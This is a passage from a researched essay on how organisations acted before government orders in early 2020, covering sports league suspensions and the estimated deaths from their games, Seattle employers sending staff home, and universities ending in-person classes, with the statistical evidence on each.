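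Even so, Italy's order came too late to stop the Bergamo club Atalanta from playing Valencia, a Spanish team, on February 19 in the Champions League, Europe's main club competition. Italy had not yet confirmed any locally transmitted case. Bergamo became the center of the European epidemic, and its mayor later called the match a "biological bomb." *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and Other Infections at Large Sports Gatherings* (Sassano, McKee and colleagues, 2020) reports that daily deaths in the province in March were 568% higher than in the same month of earlier years. The timing suggests that the match may have contributed, but it was one event among many in a region where the virus was already spreading. The paper's subtitle calls the lack of research on infection at sports events a surprising gap in knowledge.

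### Did the suspensions change what people did?

Many people who lived through the evening the NBA suspended its season think it made the public take the virus more seriously. Fauci told ESPN in 2020 that the NBA was so much a part of American culture that suspending it meant something "really, really serious" was going on. Vivek Murthy, a former surgeon general who had also advised the league, called it a powerful signal. But both men were already alarmed, so their reactions are poor evidence of how anyone else responded.

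Measuring the effect is difficult because so much happened at once. WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic earlier that day. President Trump addressed the nation at 9:01 p.m. and announced restrictions on travel from Europe. At 9:14, the actor Tom Hanks posted that he and his wife had the virus. News of Gobert's test broke at 9:27, and the NBA's announcement followed five minutes later. Daily phone-location data can't separate the effects of these events.

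*Human mobility trends during the early stage of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of American phone-location data, identifies the national emergency declaration of March 13, together with the rapid rise in cases, as a significant reason people stayed home. But the declaration restricted almost nobody, and it came two days after the NBA suspended its season and one day after the other leagues did. The study's design does not rule out that the suspensions may have caused part of the change.

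Fans had hardly changed their habits before the leagues stopped. *Mass gatherings contributed to early COVID-19 mortality* (Ahammer, Halla and Lackner, 2023) found no systematic change in ticket sales before the suspension. *Effects of large gatherings on the COVID-19 epidemic* (Carlin, Minard and colleagues, 2021) used phone data and found only a small decline in visits around the arenas in late February and early March. Most ticket holders would have kept coming, so the leagues were not simply reacting to empty seats in the way the GSMA had reacted to departing exhibitors.

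### How many deaths did the games cause?

Both groups relied on the leagues having fixed their schedules months before anyone had heard of the virus. Between March 1 and March 11, American arenas hosted 78 NBA games and 57 NHL games, with crowds averaging about 18,000. Some cities happened to have more home games than others in those 11 days. If the schedule was unrelated to how far the virus had already spread, comparing these cities should show the effect of a game.

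Ahammer and colleagues compared 242 counties, 38 with an arena and 204 next to one. In simplified form, they estimated

$$\text{deaths}_c=\beta\cdot\text{games}_c+\text{local characteristics}_c+\text{state effect}_s+\varepsilon_c,$$

where deaths are per million people in county $c$ up to April 30, and $\beta$ is the number that one more game adds. The local characteristics included population density, age, income and hospital capacity. They found that each game added about 269 confirmed cases and 15 deaths per million people, an increase of roughly 10% in deaths. As a check, they assigned the game schedules to similar counties that had no arena nearby and found no effect. A team's away games made no difference at home either, which suggests that the crowd in the arena mattered more than fans watching on television.

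The estimate depends heavily on New York. Excluding the state halves it, to 7.6 deaths per million, and leaves it only weakly significant. New York had several teams and the country's worst outbreak, which would probably have happened without the teams.

Carlin and colleagues reported much larger numbers. They estimated that each additional NBA or NHL game in an average metropolitan area led to 7,520 more cases and 658 more deaths by the end of May. This is hard to believe, because over the 135 games played it implies about 89,000 deaths, when a little over 100,000 people had died of COVID-19 in the entire United States. An earlier draft, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The Covid cost of professional sports events* (2020), estimated 783 cases and 52 deaths per game, with the death figure less than a tenth of the published one.

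The effect of games is hard to isolate because a city's number of games depends mostly on its number of teams, and cities with several teams are also large, dense and full of travelers. Carlin and colleagues acknowledged this. When they adjusted for the exact number of professional teams, the estimated effect of a game turned negative. The estimate also shrank when they left out the New York area or accounted for passengers arriving from Italy.

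Their results for college basketball are more convincing because they come from 129 smaller metropolitan areas with no NBA or NHL team, where the number of games was largely unrelated to the number of teams. They estimate that each game played there in early March led to about 34 additional deaths. That estimate held up when they adjusted for the number of teams, temperature and Italian travelers, but the effect on confirmed cases was not statistically significant.

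The more moderate estimates for professional games roughly agree. The counties that Ahammer and colleagues studied had about 145 million residents and an average of 3.5 games each. At 15 deaths per million per game, that comes to roughly 7,600 deaths by the end of April, or a little under 60 per game, which is close to the 52 in the other group's draft. These figures would be halved if the estimate without New York is more accurate. Ahammer and colleagues also cite a study of English football by Olczak and colleagues, which found about 20 additional deaths per million for each match in March 2020, even though those matches were outdoors.

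Later research supports the conclusion that big crowds spread the virus, though the effects varied widely. In the 2020 American football season, counties whose teams admitted at least 20,000 fans had 2.23 times the rate of COVID-19 spikes of counties with smaller crowds, while games with fewer than 5,000 fans showed no link to spikes, according to CIDRAP's *NFL games with many in-person fans may have spiked COVID cases*. *Impact of the Euro 2020 championship on the spread of COVID-19* attributes 840,000 cases in 12 countries to one soccer tournament, with a plausible range of 390,000 to 1.26 million.

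Stopping the crowds in March 2020 therefore mattered a good deal. The two leagues had been bringing more than 200,000 people a day into indoor arenas, and in some cities the suspension may have emptied the arena more than a week before a binding order would have. But playing without fans, which most NBA owners favored that afternoon, would also have kept the crowds out. Compared with that plan, suspending the season mainly protected the players, the referees and the staff who worked with them. The players' union had been ready to stop the games itself.

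## Seattle's large employers send staff home

On March 4, 2020, a week before the NBA suspended its season, Microsoft and Amazon asked their office staff around Seattle to work from home. Together they had about 100,000 workers in the region, according to Cassidy (2020), in *The Future of Work*. Facebook and Google made similar requests within a day. Washington State did not order residents to stay home until March 23, 19 days after Microsoft and Amazon acted. But most of the companies acted a few hours after the county had advised employers to have staff work from home, and the county's top elected official says he asked Microsoft to act.

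### How the warning reached the companies

On the morning of February 25, the computational biologist Trevor Bedford presented his projections for Seattle to the leaders of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center, where he worked. Washington State then had one known case, a man who had returned from Wuhan in January and since recovered. *Saving a city* (Fry, 2020), an account for Fortune, reports that the center's director, Thomas Lynch, devoted the next morning's breakfast with the board's leaders to the virus. The board's chair, a venture capitalist, called other investors right after breakfast.

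The city's large employers learned of the projections on the evening of February 25, at a dinner held by Challenge Seattle, a group of 19 of the area's biggest businesses and institutions, including Microsoft, Amazon and Boeing. The group usually works on housing, schools and transport. Its head, Christine Gregoire, a former state governor, went through Bedford's figures. Its chair, Susan Mullaney, told the guests how bad she thought the outbreak would be. She ran the state branch of the health care provider Kaiser Permanente, which had been doing its own modeling of the outbreak. The guests compared the virus to the influenza of 1918 and noticed that the health experts were the most worried people at the table. Some were also struck by the assessment that the CDC was six to eight weeks behind.

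Gregoire recalls "absolute shock around the table." That week, Amazon asked employees to put off non-essential travel and Microsoft withdrew from a conference for game developers, but eight days passed before either company asked its Seattle staff to stay home. The Hutchinson center, whose own scientist had given the warning, also waited until March 4.

Meanwhile, scientists found proof that the virus was spreading locally. Much of it came from the Seattle Flu Study, which had been collecting nasal swabs since 2018 to track respiratory viruses across the city. The swabs came from hospitals, kiosks in busy places and people who mailed them in from home (Perofsky, Hansen and colleagues, 2024, *Impacts of human mobility on the citywide transmission dynamics*). The study could therefore find infections in people whom no doctor suspected of having COVID-19.

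The testing rules made such infections almost impossible to find any other way. Until February 27, the CDC recommended prioritizing tests for people who had traveled to an affected area or been exposed to a known case (Bedford, Greninger and colleagues, 2020, *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state*). Someone who caught the virus from a stranger in Seattle fit neither description. Official emails published by the watchdog group American Oversight show that the federal government announced in February that Seattle was taking part in a CDC surveillance project. Local health officials had heard nothing about the project and drafted a statement saying they were not taking part. They did not settle on a plan to use the Flu Study until February 22.

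The study's scientists violated state and federal guidelines by testing samples, and found the virus in a high school student who had not traveled. Officials announced the case on February 28. Kravarik and Sidner report for CNN that Francis Riedo, a hospital doctor in the suburb of Kirkland, independently chose two patients to test who had not been abroad, and both were positive. Over the next five days, the hospital tested 42 more and found 32 infected.

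Bedford then compared the student's virus with samples from elsewhere. The virus gains about two mutations a month, so the number of differences between two samples gives a rough date for their common ancestor. The student's sample was closely related to the one from the January case. On February 29, Bedford shared an analysis suggesting that the virus had been circulating unnoticed for weeks and had probably infected hundreds of people.

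Later work supported this. Bedford and colleagues analyzed 455 viral genomes from Washington State and found that 84% most likely descended from a single introduction, with a common ancestor around February 2. Infections in that branch doubled about every 3.4 days. *The emergence of SARS-CoV-2 in Europe and North America* also places the start of the state's outbreak around the beginning of February.

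The Flu Study's samples give a rough idea of the outbreak's size. All 5,270 samples from January 1 to February 20 were negative, and 65 of the 5,112 collected over the following three and a half weeks were positive. Bedford and colleagues estimate that on March 1 about 1.1% of people with an acute respiratory illness had the virus, and that about 4.5% of the population had such an illness. Multiplying the two gives 0.05% of the population, or roughly 1,700 people in a metropolitan area of 3.5 million. They acknowledge that this conversion is crude, but King County, which includes Seattle, had confirmed only 21 cases by March 3.

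### From the first call to the first memo

Officials announced the first known American death from Covid-19 on the morning of Saturday, February 29. The man had died in Kirkland, less than 10 miles from Microsoft's headquarters, and by 4 p.m. the company's leaders were on a call about it. According to a New York Times report reprinted in the NZ Herald, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, worried that clever people with no expertise would make poor decisions, and said that nobody on the call had a doctorate in public health. Colleen Daly, who worked on employee health at Microsoft and had joined the call at a colleague's request, told him that she had one.

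Daly, who was on a ski slope in Canada, contacted people she knew at the county health department and learned that the outbreak was centered on a nursing home. She said this helped to "bring down the alarm a little bit." The leaders decided to follow public health guidance, and that night they told employees that officials had no indication of wide community transmission. Bedford's analysis, shared the same day, suggested otherwise. Microsoft had an expert with excellent contacts, but those contacts worked at the health department, which was only beginning to understand how far the virus had spread.

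On Sunday evening, Challenge Seattle held an emergency call for executives and county officials. It became a daily call open to the whole business community, and as many as 200 people took part. The companies agreed to respond in the same way where they could, including on remote work, and to share their plans in advance. Officials gave them early notice of new policies. Smith and Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, swapped drafts of their companies' unreleased announcements.

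The virus had already reached their offices. On March 3, Amazon told staff that an employee at its headquarters had tested positive. The employee had eaten dinner at Facebook's Seattle office the night before falling ill, and Facebook soon had a confirmed case too.

The Seattle technology news site GeekWire kept a running log of announcements that week. The times below are when GeekWire posted each item, so some decisions came a little earlier. The Facebook entry also draws on SiliconANGLE (2020).

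| Posted (Pacific time) | Organization | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| March 4, 10:11 a.m. | Google | Staff in Washington State may work from home; no visitors |
| March 4, 2:31 p.m. | County health officials | Advise people to work from home and postpone gatherings |
| March 4, 4:23 p.m. | Nordstrom | Encourages staff to work from home if they can |
| March 4, 4:56 p.m. | Microsoft | Recommends working from home until March 25 |
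| March 4, 5:05 p.m. | Fred Hutchinson center | Requires remote work until March 31, except for essential staff |
| March 4, 7:25 p.m. | Facebook | Closes an office after a contractor tests positive; asks Seattle staff to work from home until the end of March |
| March 4, 11:09 p.m. | Amazon | Asks staff to work from home until March 31 |
| March 5, 8:00 a.m. | Google | Asks everyone who can work remotely to do so |

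Late on the evening of Wednesday, March 4, Amazon emailed its Seattle staff advising them to work from home, according to GeekWire, which obtained the email. Kravarik and Sidner write that thousands of workers left Seattle's streets three days after the February 29 death, which would be March 3, but Amazon's message that day was only about the infected employee. Other articles about Amazon sending people home date from March 12, when it extended the advice to the rest of the world.

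According to the New York Times, Microsoft permitted remote work on March 4 and insisted on it the next day. But the company's first memo already went further than permission, recommending that everyone who could do their job from home stay there.

### What the county asked for

On March 4, King County officials issued their broadest advice yet. They recommended that employers let staff work from home, that people over 60 or with underlying conditions avoid crowds, and that organizers consider postponing events. The recommendations were not binding. The county executive, Dow Constantine, said the county's actions were "forming the model" that other parts of the country would follow.

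Microsoft told employees that it was changing its guidance "in response to these new recommendations" from the county, and GeekWire reported that Amazon also relied on them in its email to staff. Microsoft could respond in under three hours because, as Smith told the New York Times, it had known in advance what the county was going to recommend. Of the four big technology companies, only Google had acted before the county's advice, and at that point it was only giving its staff the option of working from home.

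Besides publishing advice, Constantine asked Microsoft's president to send staff home so that the threat would seem real, he told Charles Duhigg for an April 2020 article in The New Yorker. The New York Times report, based on interviews with five Microsoft executives, mentions the advance notice but no such request. Both accounts can be true, and each side had some reason to remember its own role as larger. Seattle's mayor, Jenny Durkan, told CNN that officials had included the technology companies in their plans "from the beginning," which fits better with a joint decision than with companies acting ahead of a slow government.

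King County had the power to restrict gatherings, but it first gave advice and asked a software company for help. Its health officer, Jeff Duchin, later gave several reasons for starting with advice in *How public health officials decide when to order closures* (2020), an article on the health department's blog, Public Health Insider. Americans had not used measures such as closures in over 100 years, and there were no national criteria for when to begin. Testing was so limited that officials could not tell how close they were to the peak. They also wanted to see how well voluntary measures worked before making any mandatory.

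A voluntary policy depends on people taking it seriously, and Microsoft could persuade them to in a way that a county press conference could not. Jon Scholes, head of the Downtown Seattle Association, said the two big companies' decisions "clearly signaled to others to take similar steps."

The same advice had less effect on organizations that stood to lose more by following it. *Health Officials Recommended Canceling Events. Then 33K Attended A Seattle Sounders Game* (Armstrong and Kamb, 2020) reports that Duchin emailed colleagues on the afternoon of March 6 that he wanted to cancel large gatherings "now." The next day, the Sounders, the city's professional soccer team, played in front of 33,000 people. Duchin later argued that the match had posed no significant threat and noted that the crowd was smaller than usual. The county banned events of more than 250 people on March 11. A soccer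 club that cancels a match gives up the whole event, whereas Microsoft's engineers submitted slightly fewer code changes on their first day at home and then recovered their pace.

The county probably determined the day the companies sent staff home. Without its advice, they would probably have reached a similar policy a little later, though less uniformly. Microsoft had decided on February 29 to follow official guidance, and in mid-March it was still asking staff in other countries to stay home only where health officials recommended it, which suggests that it would have waited. But Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft all learned of infected workers within about three days, and each would have had to close at least some buildings or explain why it had not.

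### The price of acting alone

F5 Networks, another Seattle technology company, acted several days before the county's advice. Late on Friday, February 28, its chief executive, François Locoh-Donou, learned that an employee had been in close contact with one of the state's three confirmed cases. The employee had been coming to work in the company's new 48-floor tower and riding its elevators. The test result would take a few days, and F5's managers spent the weekend consulting experts and closed the tower for cleaning.

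After the closure, Locoh-Donou felt that F5 could not send 10 executives from the tower to sit in a room with investors and analysts at an event in New York. The company cancelled the event at the last minute, and its share price fell. The employee then tested negative. Locoh-Donou told Fry that for a couple of days "it looked like a bad decision."

Stock prices in general were swinging sharply at the time, so the cancellation may not explain the whole fall. On February 28 F5 could not know the test result, so closing the tower was equally reasonable whether the result was positive or negative. But investors saw only a company disrupting its business over an infection that did not exist. A manager who expects this reaction has good reason to wait for the test result, even when waiting is more dangerous.

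The companies that moved on March 4 had much less reason to fear that investors would accuse them of panicking, because they could cite the county's advice and their competitors were doing the same thing that day. Getting companies to act together may have been the most useful thing the Challenge Seattle calls achieved, since the executives on them already knew about the virus but a company acting alone could still have looked foolish.

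With its campus empty, Microsoft had no work for many of the 4,500 hourly workers who staffed its cafes and drove its shuttles. On one of the calls, Smith raised the idea of paying them anyway, and he concluded from the reaction that a quick announcement would "give air cover to other employers." Ninety minutes after Microsoft's leaders agreed, the company posted *As we work to protect public health*, which promised to keep paying the hourly workers. The next day Amazon made the same promise to about 10,000 hourly workers at its Seattle and Bellevue campuses, and the travel company Expedia followed.

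Not everyone could work remotely. *Amazon tells employees to work from home if they can* (Vanian, 2020) reported that Amazon's policy left out warehouse workers and drivers. Other large employers in the area, including Boeing, Costco and Starbucks, kept many of their staff at work.

### How remote work spread to other cities

Companies outside Seattle were also sending people home that week. When Microsoft made its announcement, Twitter, the payments company Square and the bank JPMorgan were already asking some staff to work remotely, according to ITWeb. Google had told its Dublin employees to stay home after a reported case there.

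Large companies also applied local advice to their offices elsewhere. Microsoft's memo of March 4 covered employees in the San Francisco Bay Area, although the only local guidance it cited was King County's. The Bay Area's first stay-at-home orders came 12 days later. On March 5 the Seattle software company Moz closed its offices in Seattle and Vancouver, Canada. Amazon asked its Bay Area staff on March 6 to work from home for the rest of the month. It gave the same advice in New York and northern Italy before extending it worldwide on March 12, BNN Bloomberg reported. That was eight days after the first email to Seattle staff.

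A county health department has no authority over an office in another state, but a company with offices in several places can apply the strictest advice to all of them. One reason to do so is that a single rule is easier to explain to employees than a different one for each city. Some employees in San Francisco or New York were soon following King County's advice, though few employees there would have been reading its health notices.

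### Did the decisions slow the virus?

More than 40,000 people normally came to Microsoft's main campus each day, but by mid-March fewer than 5,000 did. King County's timeline, *Our COVID-19 response*, records that bus ridership had fallen 45% by March 13, ten days before the stay-at-home order. The Kent Reporter wrote that Facebook location data showed people moving around less from early March.

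Durkan has said that the first phase of telecommuting "really started breaking the back of the virus." The evidence supports a weaker claim. The Institute for Disease Modeling, near Seattle, estimated the effective reproduction number, which is how many people each infected person goes on to infect. An epidemic grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Public Health Insider's *Research shows COVID-19 transmission decline slowing, rapid rise in disease at risk* (2020) reports that it fell from about 3 in early March to near 1 by April 4. But by then the state had also closed schools and ordered people to stay home, so remote work can explain only part of the fall.

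Perofsky and colleagues looked at a shorter period. They compared the two weeks before February 29 with the two weeks after and found that the virus's reproduction number dropped by 39%, with a plausible range of 25% to 54%. The second period came before the stay-at-home order, and most of it before the limits on gatherings and the closure of schools. Applied to a starting value of 3, a drop of 39% gives

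$$3\times(1-0.39)\approx 1.8,$$

which is much slower growth but still growth. Stopping the epidemic from growing would have required a drop of 67%. This agrees with the institute's finding that the epidemic was still growing on March 18. One of its researchers called the progress up to then "precarious and insufficient," according to Public Health Insider (2020).

The 39% figure should be treated with some caution because testing was expanding rapidly in early March. Perofsky and colleagues say they limited this problem by using estimates for the new virus only from after February 28, but that is hard to reconcile with a comparison that begins two weeks earlier. They also found that movement changed after the virus's transmission did. They conclude that residents were probably reacting to case counts or restrictions, and that the data do not show that reduced movement lowered transmission.

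Other viruses provide better evidence. The Flu Study had been testing for them all along, so the rush to test for COVID-19 cannot explain why they declined. Over the same weeks, the reproduction number fell by 43% for one influenza strain, 29% for the rhinoviruses that cause many colds, and 20% to 25% for the older seasonal coronaviruses. Transmission of these viruses fell after people's movements changed. Some were already declining as winter ended, but that is unlikely to explain why so many fell at once.

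Seattle had also had a kind of trial run in February 2019, when heavy snow closed schools and many workplaces for almost two weeks. Although nobody was afraid of a new disease at the time, the reproduction number of respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections in small children, fell by nearly 40%, and those of two influenza strains fell by 12% and 19%. Transmission of several viruses rose again when the city reopened.

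Keeping people away from work and school therefore does slow respiratory viruses, but neither the snowstorm nor March 2020 shows how much of the effect came from offices and how much from schools. The University of Washington announced on March 6 that it would stop in-person teaching, and several large school districts closed within a week of the companies' decisions. Perofsky and colleagues found that for most of the older viruses, visits to schools and colleges were among the best predictors of transmission before the pandemic. COVID-19 spread more readily among adults than many of those viruses did, so offices may have mattered more to its spread than to theirs. These data also don't show what share of the 39% came from Microsoft's and Amazon's employees rather than from everyone else who had seen the news from Kirkland.

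## Universities end classes in person

On March 6, 2020, two days after Microsoft and Amazon asked their Seattle office staff to work from home, the University of Washington announced that it would stop holding classes in person. Within two weeks every large American university had announced the same, most of them before any state had issued a stay-at-home order. But most of those universities are public, so their early closures are better evidence that self-governing institutions acted before central government than that private companies did.

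### From Seattle to the rest of the country

The University of Washington moved classes and exams online from Monday, March 9, until the quarter ended on March 20. Its announcement, *To keep our community healthy*, cited the spread of the virus in the region and consultation with public health officials. KNKX reported that the university had more than 57,000 students and that a staff member had just tested "presumptive positive". Dormitories and dining halls stayed open, and sports events were to go ahead as scheduled. Young (2020) reported in *Universities in Washington State Halt In-Person Classes Over Coronavirus Concerns* that Seattle University made a similar decision hours later, and called the University of Washington the first in the country to do this.

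Stanford followed the same evening. The day before, it had said it expected classes to continue through the quarter, according to the Mountain View Voice (2020). The decision came less than three hours after the university announced its first confirmed case, according to The Stanford Daily's *Winter quarter classes, finals to be conducted remotely due to coronavirus concerns* (2020). The provost, Persis Drell, wrote in *Letter from Provost Drell with COVID-19 updates* (2020) that the change was meant both to slow the virus and "to ease anxiety in our community."

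WGBH (2020) reported that by the morning of March 9, more than 20 colleges with over 200,000 students had cancelled in-person classes, including Princeton, Columbia and Rice. By March 10, the number of students affected had passed half a million, according to KCUR (2020). That morning, Harvard told students not to come back after the spring recess and planned to have all teaching online by March 23 (Harvard University's *COVID-19*).

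For three of the early universities, the local binding orders came as follows:

| University | Announcement | First local limit on gatherings | First stay-at-home order |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington | March 6 | March 11 | March 23 |
| Stanford | March 6 | March 9 | March 16 |
| Columbia | By March 9 | March 12 | March 20 |

Harvard's announcement came five days before any US state or territory issued a stay-at-home order.

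Washington State also made a rule specifically for universities. *Proclamation by the Governor* (2020), signed on March 13, prohibited in-person classes at public and private institutions from March 17 to April 24. By then the University of Washington had held no in-person classes for a week, and its quarter had four days left. The order mattered more for the next quarter, which the university had hoped to start normally on March 30. The governor acknowledged the sequence in June, writing in *Proclamation by the Governor Amending Proclamations 20-05 and 20-12* (2020) that many institutions had "unilaterally moved to remote instruction".

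These universities acted before binding orders, but not against official advice. King County and Santa Clara County, where Stanford is, had already advised postponing gatherings. The universities went further by ending ordinary in-person classes of every size. The CDC's March 6 guidance for colleges, as Young describes it, covered planning and preparing for cases.

The main wave came the following week. Cevasco, North and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 observations and accompanying dataset of non-pharmaceutical interventions across U.S. universities*, went through the websites of 575 four-year universities with at least 5,000 students each. All 575 announced a move online between March 4 and March 20, and 73% of them did so in the three days from March 11 to March 13. (The first date suggests that some less prominent institution may have beaten the University of Washington by two days.)

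Counts that include smaller colleges show a similar pattern. Mangrum and Niekamp (2020), in *JUE Insight*, found that only 9 of 1,326 four-year institutions had suspended in-person classes before March 9, but over 80%, or at least 1,060, had done so by March 15. Geraci (2020), in *Impacts on Higher Education in the U.S. by COVID-19*, had confirmed more than 1,113 institutions partly or wholly online by March 27, and *Tracking Campus Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) counted over 1,400 by April 4. The trackers covered different sets of institutions, so the difference between these totals does not measure late closures.

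### What made it possible, and what it cost

Unlike a canceled festival, which has nothing left to sell, a university can keep teaching after it closes its lecture halls. Most universities already had software for sharing course materials, and Stanford told instructors to use it and to set take-home exams. Midland University, a college of 1,400 students in Nebraska, had given every student and professor an iPad and could go online with less than 48 hours' notice, according to *4 Colleges, 2 Weeks, One Choice* (Ellis, 2020), an account for the Chronicle of Higher Education. Prairie View A&M, a historically Black public university near Houston, was less ready because dozens of its professors were not using its online course system that semester and some students had unreliable internet.

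Harvard's president and its student newspaper gave different accounts of the first day of online classes. The president, Lawrence Bacow, wrote in *The View from Mass Hall* (Bacow, 2020) that 57,500 students joined 5,800 online classes or meetings and only six had technical problems. The Harvard Crimson (2020) later reported that an introductory economics course started 40 minutes late and that many other classes also had trouble.

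The academic calendar also made it easier to end in-person classes. Stanford and the University of Washington had two weeks of the quarter left, so they gave up very little teaching. Harvard's recess began on March 13, which gave its professors a week without classes to prepare. It also gave Harvard a deadline for deciding, because students were about to travel and might bring the virus back. Few universities thought they were closing for long, so a president could present the decision as a precaution of a few weeks. Around March 11, Campus Technology's *Coronavirus Response* (2020) reported that only Amherst College had committed to teaching online until at least May, and that most others had planned only for March.

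Bacow expected critics to call the decision premature, but reasoned that "the cost of being wrong was asymmetrical." Closing too soon would waste money and inconvenience people, while closing too late might kill some of them. In symbols, if a needless closure costs $C$, a failure to close during an outbreak costs $L$, and the probability of an outbreak is $p$, then closing is better when

$$p\,L>C,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{C}{L}.$$

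If $L$ is 50 times $C$, a 2% chance of an outbreak is enough to justify ending in-person classes. The organizer of South by Southwest could have made the same calculation, but for an uninsured festival, $C$ might have included bankruptcy. Harvard could survive the loss. The Crimson reported a $415 million shortfall for the 2020 fiscal year, though that figure includes far more than the effects of the March 10 decision.

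Other institutions had a financial reason to wait. A private company ran Prairie View's student housing and had indicated that it would not refund room and board, so the university would have had to fund any refunds itself. The university's president, Ruth Simmons, also worried about students who relied on the campus for safety and regular meals. "I came for a family I didn't have at home," one student wrote on Twitter. Prairie View extended its spring break and postponed the decision about in-person classes until March 17, when Simmons told colleagues they had been "temporizing". It then moved classes online, but let students stay in the dormitories and offered those who left a partial refund or credit.

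Harvard gave its students five days' notice to leave their rooms by March 15, according to The Harvard Crimson. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard faces coronavirus impact* (2020) describes how the university scrambled to find funds for students on financial aid. Students who went home to other continents sometimes attended class in the middle of the night. Within a day of Harvard's announcement, Times Higher Education's *Shift to online education spreads in US, covering entire states* (2020) reported fears for low-income and international students.

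### Why some closed sooner than others

Several institutions acted when they did because of a nearby infection. Midland acted on March 7 because more than 60 of its students, most of them football players, had volunteered at a Special Olympics tournament attended by a woman who turned out to have the virus. Union College in New York State had planned to finish its term in person and then teach online for two weeks. On March 12, the day it meant to announce this plan, a staff member tested positive. Within hours the college suspended classes and told students to pack as if they would not return.

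Local case counts can't explain the national pattern, though. Cevasco and colleagues compared the number of confirmed cases in each university's state on the day it announced the move online. The average was 14 in Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee, and 362 in the Pacific states. If all universities had waited for the same number of local cases, and cases doubled every three days, universities in the two regions would have moved online about two weeks apart. Instead, nearly three-quarters of universities nationwide moved within the same three days.

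Universities may have closed at about the same time because they imitated one another or because they reacted separately to the same news. Bryan Alexander, a Georgetown University specialist who kept a running list of closures, told WGBH that higher education has "a very strong herd mentality". Harvard's announcement noted that its peers had made similar decisions, and Midland's president knew what the University of Washington had done the day before. *Tracking Campus Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic* also found some suggestive evidence that institutions looked to their peers and responded to pressure from state governments. But from March 11 to 13, WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic, the NBA stopped playing and the US president declared a national emergency. Separate reactions to this news would have produced much the same cluster of closures. The evidence for imitation is stronger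 for that autumn, when Acton, Cook and Luedtke (2022) found that colleges followed their peers in deciding whether to reopen.

Cevasco, Roess and colleagues (2021), in *Survival analysis of factors affecting the timing of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions*, looked for what distinguished the earlier universities from the later ones. They used a Cox model, which estimates the chance that a university announces on a given day if it has not done so already:

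$$h_i(t)=h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x_i}.$$

Here $h_0(t)$ is the rate common to all universities on day $t$, and $x_i$ is a characteristic such as public ownership. The hazard ratio $e^{\beta}$ is the factor by which that characteristic multiplies the rate. The ratio was 0.79 for public universities compared with private ones, with a plausible range of 0.64 to 0.98. It was 0.80 for universities in states with Republican rather than Democratic governors, and 0.64 for those in congressional districts held by Republicans rather than Democrats. Universities with more foreign students and more racially diverse faculties acted somewhat earlier. Having a medical school, a school of public health or a hospital made no detectable difference, so in-house expertise seems to have mattered less than one might expect.

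These differences are real but small. A hazard ratio of 0.79 means that if half of the remaining private universities announced on a given day, about 42% of the remaining public ones did. Since most universities announced within three days, this amounts to a delay of a day or less. Ownership mattered more for dormitories, where the ratio was 0.50.

The same analysis found no sign that more cases in a state led to earlier closures, but its measure of cases can't show whether they did. Cevasco and colleagues grouped universities by the number of cases in each one's state on the day it announced its closure. Cases were growing quickly everywhere, so waiting to announce would by itself put a university in a higher group.

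Of the 575 universities, 409 were public. States own and partly fund these institutions, and Times Higher Education reported that by March 11 entire states were moving their universities online. The University of Washington and Berkeley therefore shouldn't be counted as private organizations that acted before governments. But like Stanford and Harvard, they had the authority to cancel their own classes without waiting for a governor. The small gap between public and private universities suggests that this authority mattered more than who owned them.

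### Did sending students home slow the virus?

The closures prevented many contacts between people. Mangrum and Niekamp cite research showing that the average Cornell University student shares classrooms with 529 other students in a semester. But more than 80% of the universities in Cevasco's dataset also discouraged students from staying in campus housing, which sent millions of people to other towns, often to live with older relatives.

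Mangrum and Niekamp measured one part of the effect using the timing of spring break, which universities, like the sports leagues with their seasons, had scheduled long before the pandemic. At 213 of the 1,326 institutions, the break ended before March 9, so students traveled and came back as usual. At the other 1,113, most students left for the break or because of the closure, and did not return. Phone-location data showed that during the early breaks, phones normally on campus overnight were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be over 50 kilometers away, and that afterward they returned at the same rate.

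The economists then compared 120 counties where at least a quarter of college students had an early break with 635 where fewer did. Leaving out an adjustment for the size of the student population, they estimated

$$\text{growth}_{cw}=\beta_w\cdot\text{early}_c+\text{county effect}_c+\text{week effect}_w+\varepsilon_{cw},$$

where growth is the growth rate of confirmed cases in county $c$ in week $w$, and $\beta_w$ is the extra growth in early-break counties that week. The two groups had followed the same course before students returned. In the first week afterward, growth was 2.1 percentage points higher in the early-break counties, and in the second week 3.6 points higher, which fits returning students infecting others. By April 30 these counties had 20% more confirmed cases per person. Growth in deaths may also have risen three to five weeks after the students' return, but that result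 is only weakly significant.

The effect varied with students' travel. In the first week, it was 3.9 points in counties whose students had traveled most by air, and about 3.3 points for travel to New York City or Florida. The early-break counties were also denser on average, which could also have sped up the spread of the virus, but the result held when Mangrum and Niekamp removed the three counties responsible for that difference. Like other case figures from that spring, these depend on who could get tested.

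This is fairly good evidence that Bacow was right to worry about students returning from the recess. It doesn't show that the closures reduced infections overall, because the study counts cases only in the university's county. If a student caught the virus on campus and passed it to a parent in another state, those infections would appear in the figures for the parent's county. Niekamp made this point in WEIS Radio's *Spring breakers may have brought COVID-19 back to their communities, study says*, and thought the study probably understated how far student travel had spread the virus. That autumn, researchers quoted by Indiana University's O'Neill School (2020) warned that once students were on campus, sending them home, especially if they were sick, risked spreading the virus to their home communities.

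The number of students who carried the virus home depended on when their university closed. Perhaps 0.05% of people in Seattle had the virus on March 1, according to the rough estimate based on the Flu Study's samples. At that rate, a campus of 10,000 students would have sent home about 5 infected students. Two weeks later, with infections doubling every 3.4 days, it would have sent home over 80. Universities had little chance of finding these students before they left, since tests were scarce and many young people had no symptoms. Closing early therefore spread the virus to other places much less than closing late, and most universities probably reduced spread on balance by closing when they did.

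The University of Washington moved classes online but kept its dormitories open, which avoided some of this travel. Campus Technology reported that a few colleges asked students to stay for that reason. But crowded dormitories had their own risks, and students could still meet outside class. *COVID-19 Outbreak Among College Students After a Spring Break Trip to Mexico* (Lewis, Sanchez and colleagues, 2020) reports that 60 of 183 people who traveled from Austin between March 14 and 19 tested positive, along with four of their contacts at home and in the community.

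## People stay home before they are ordered to

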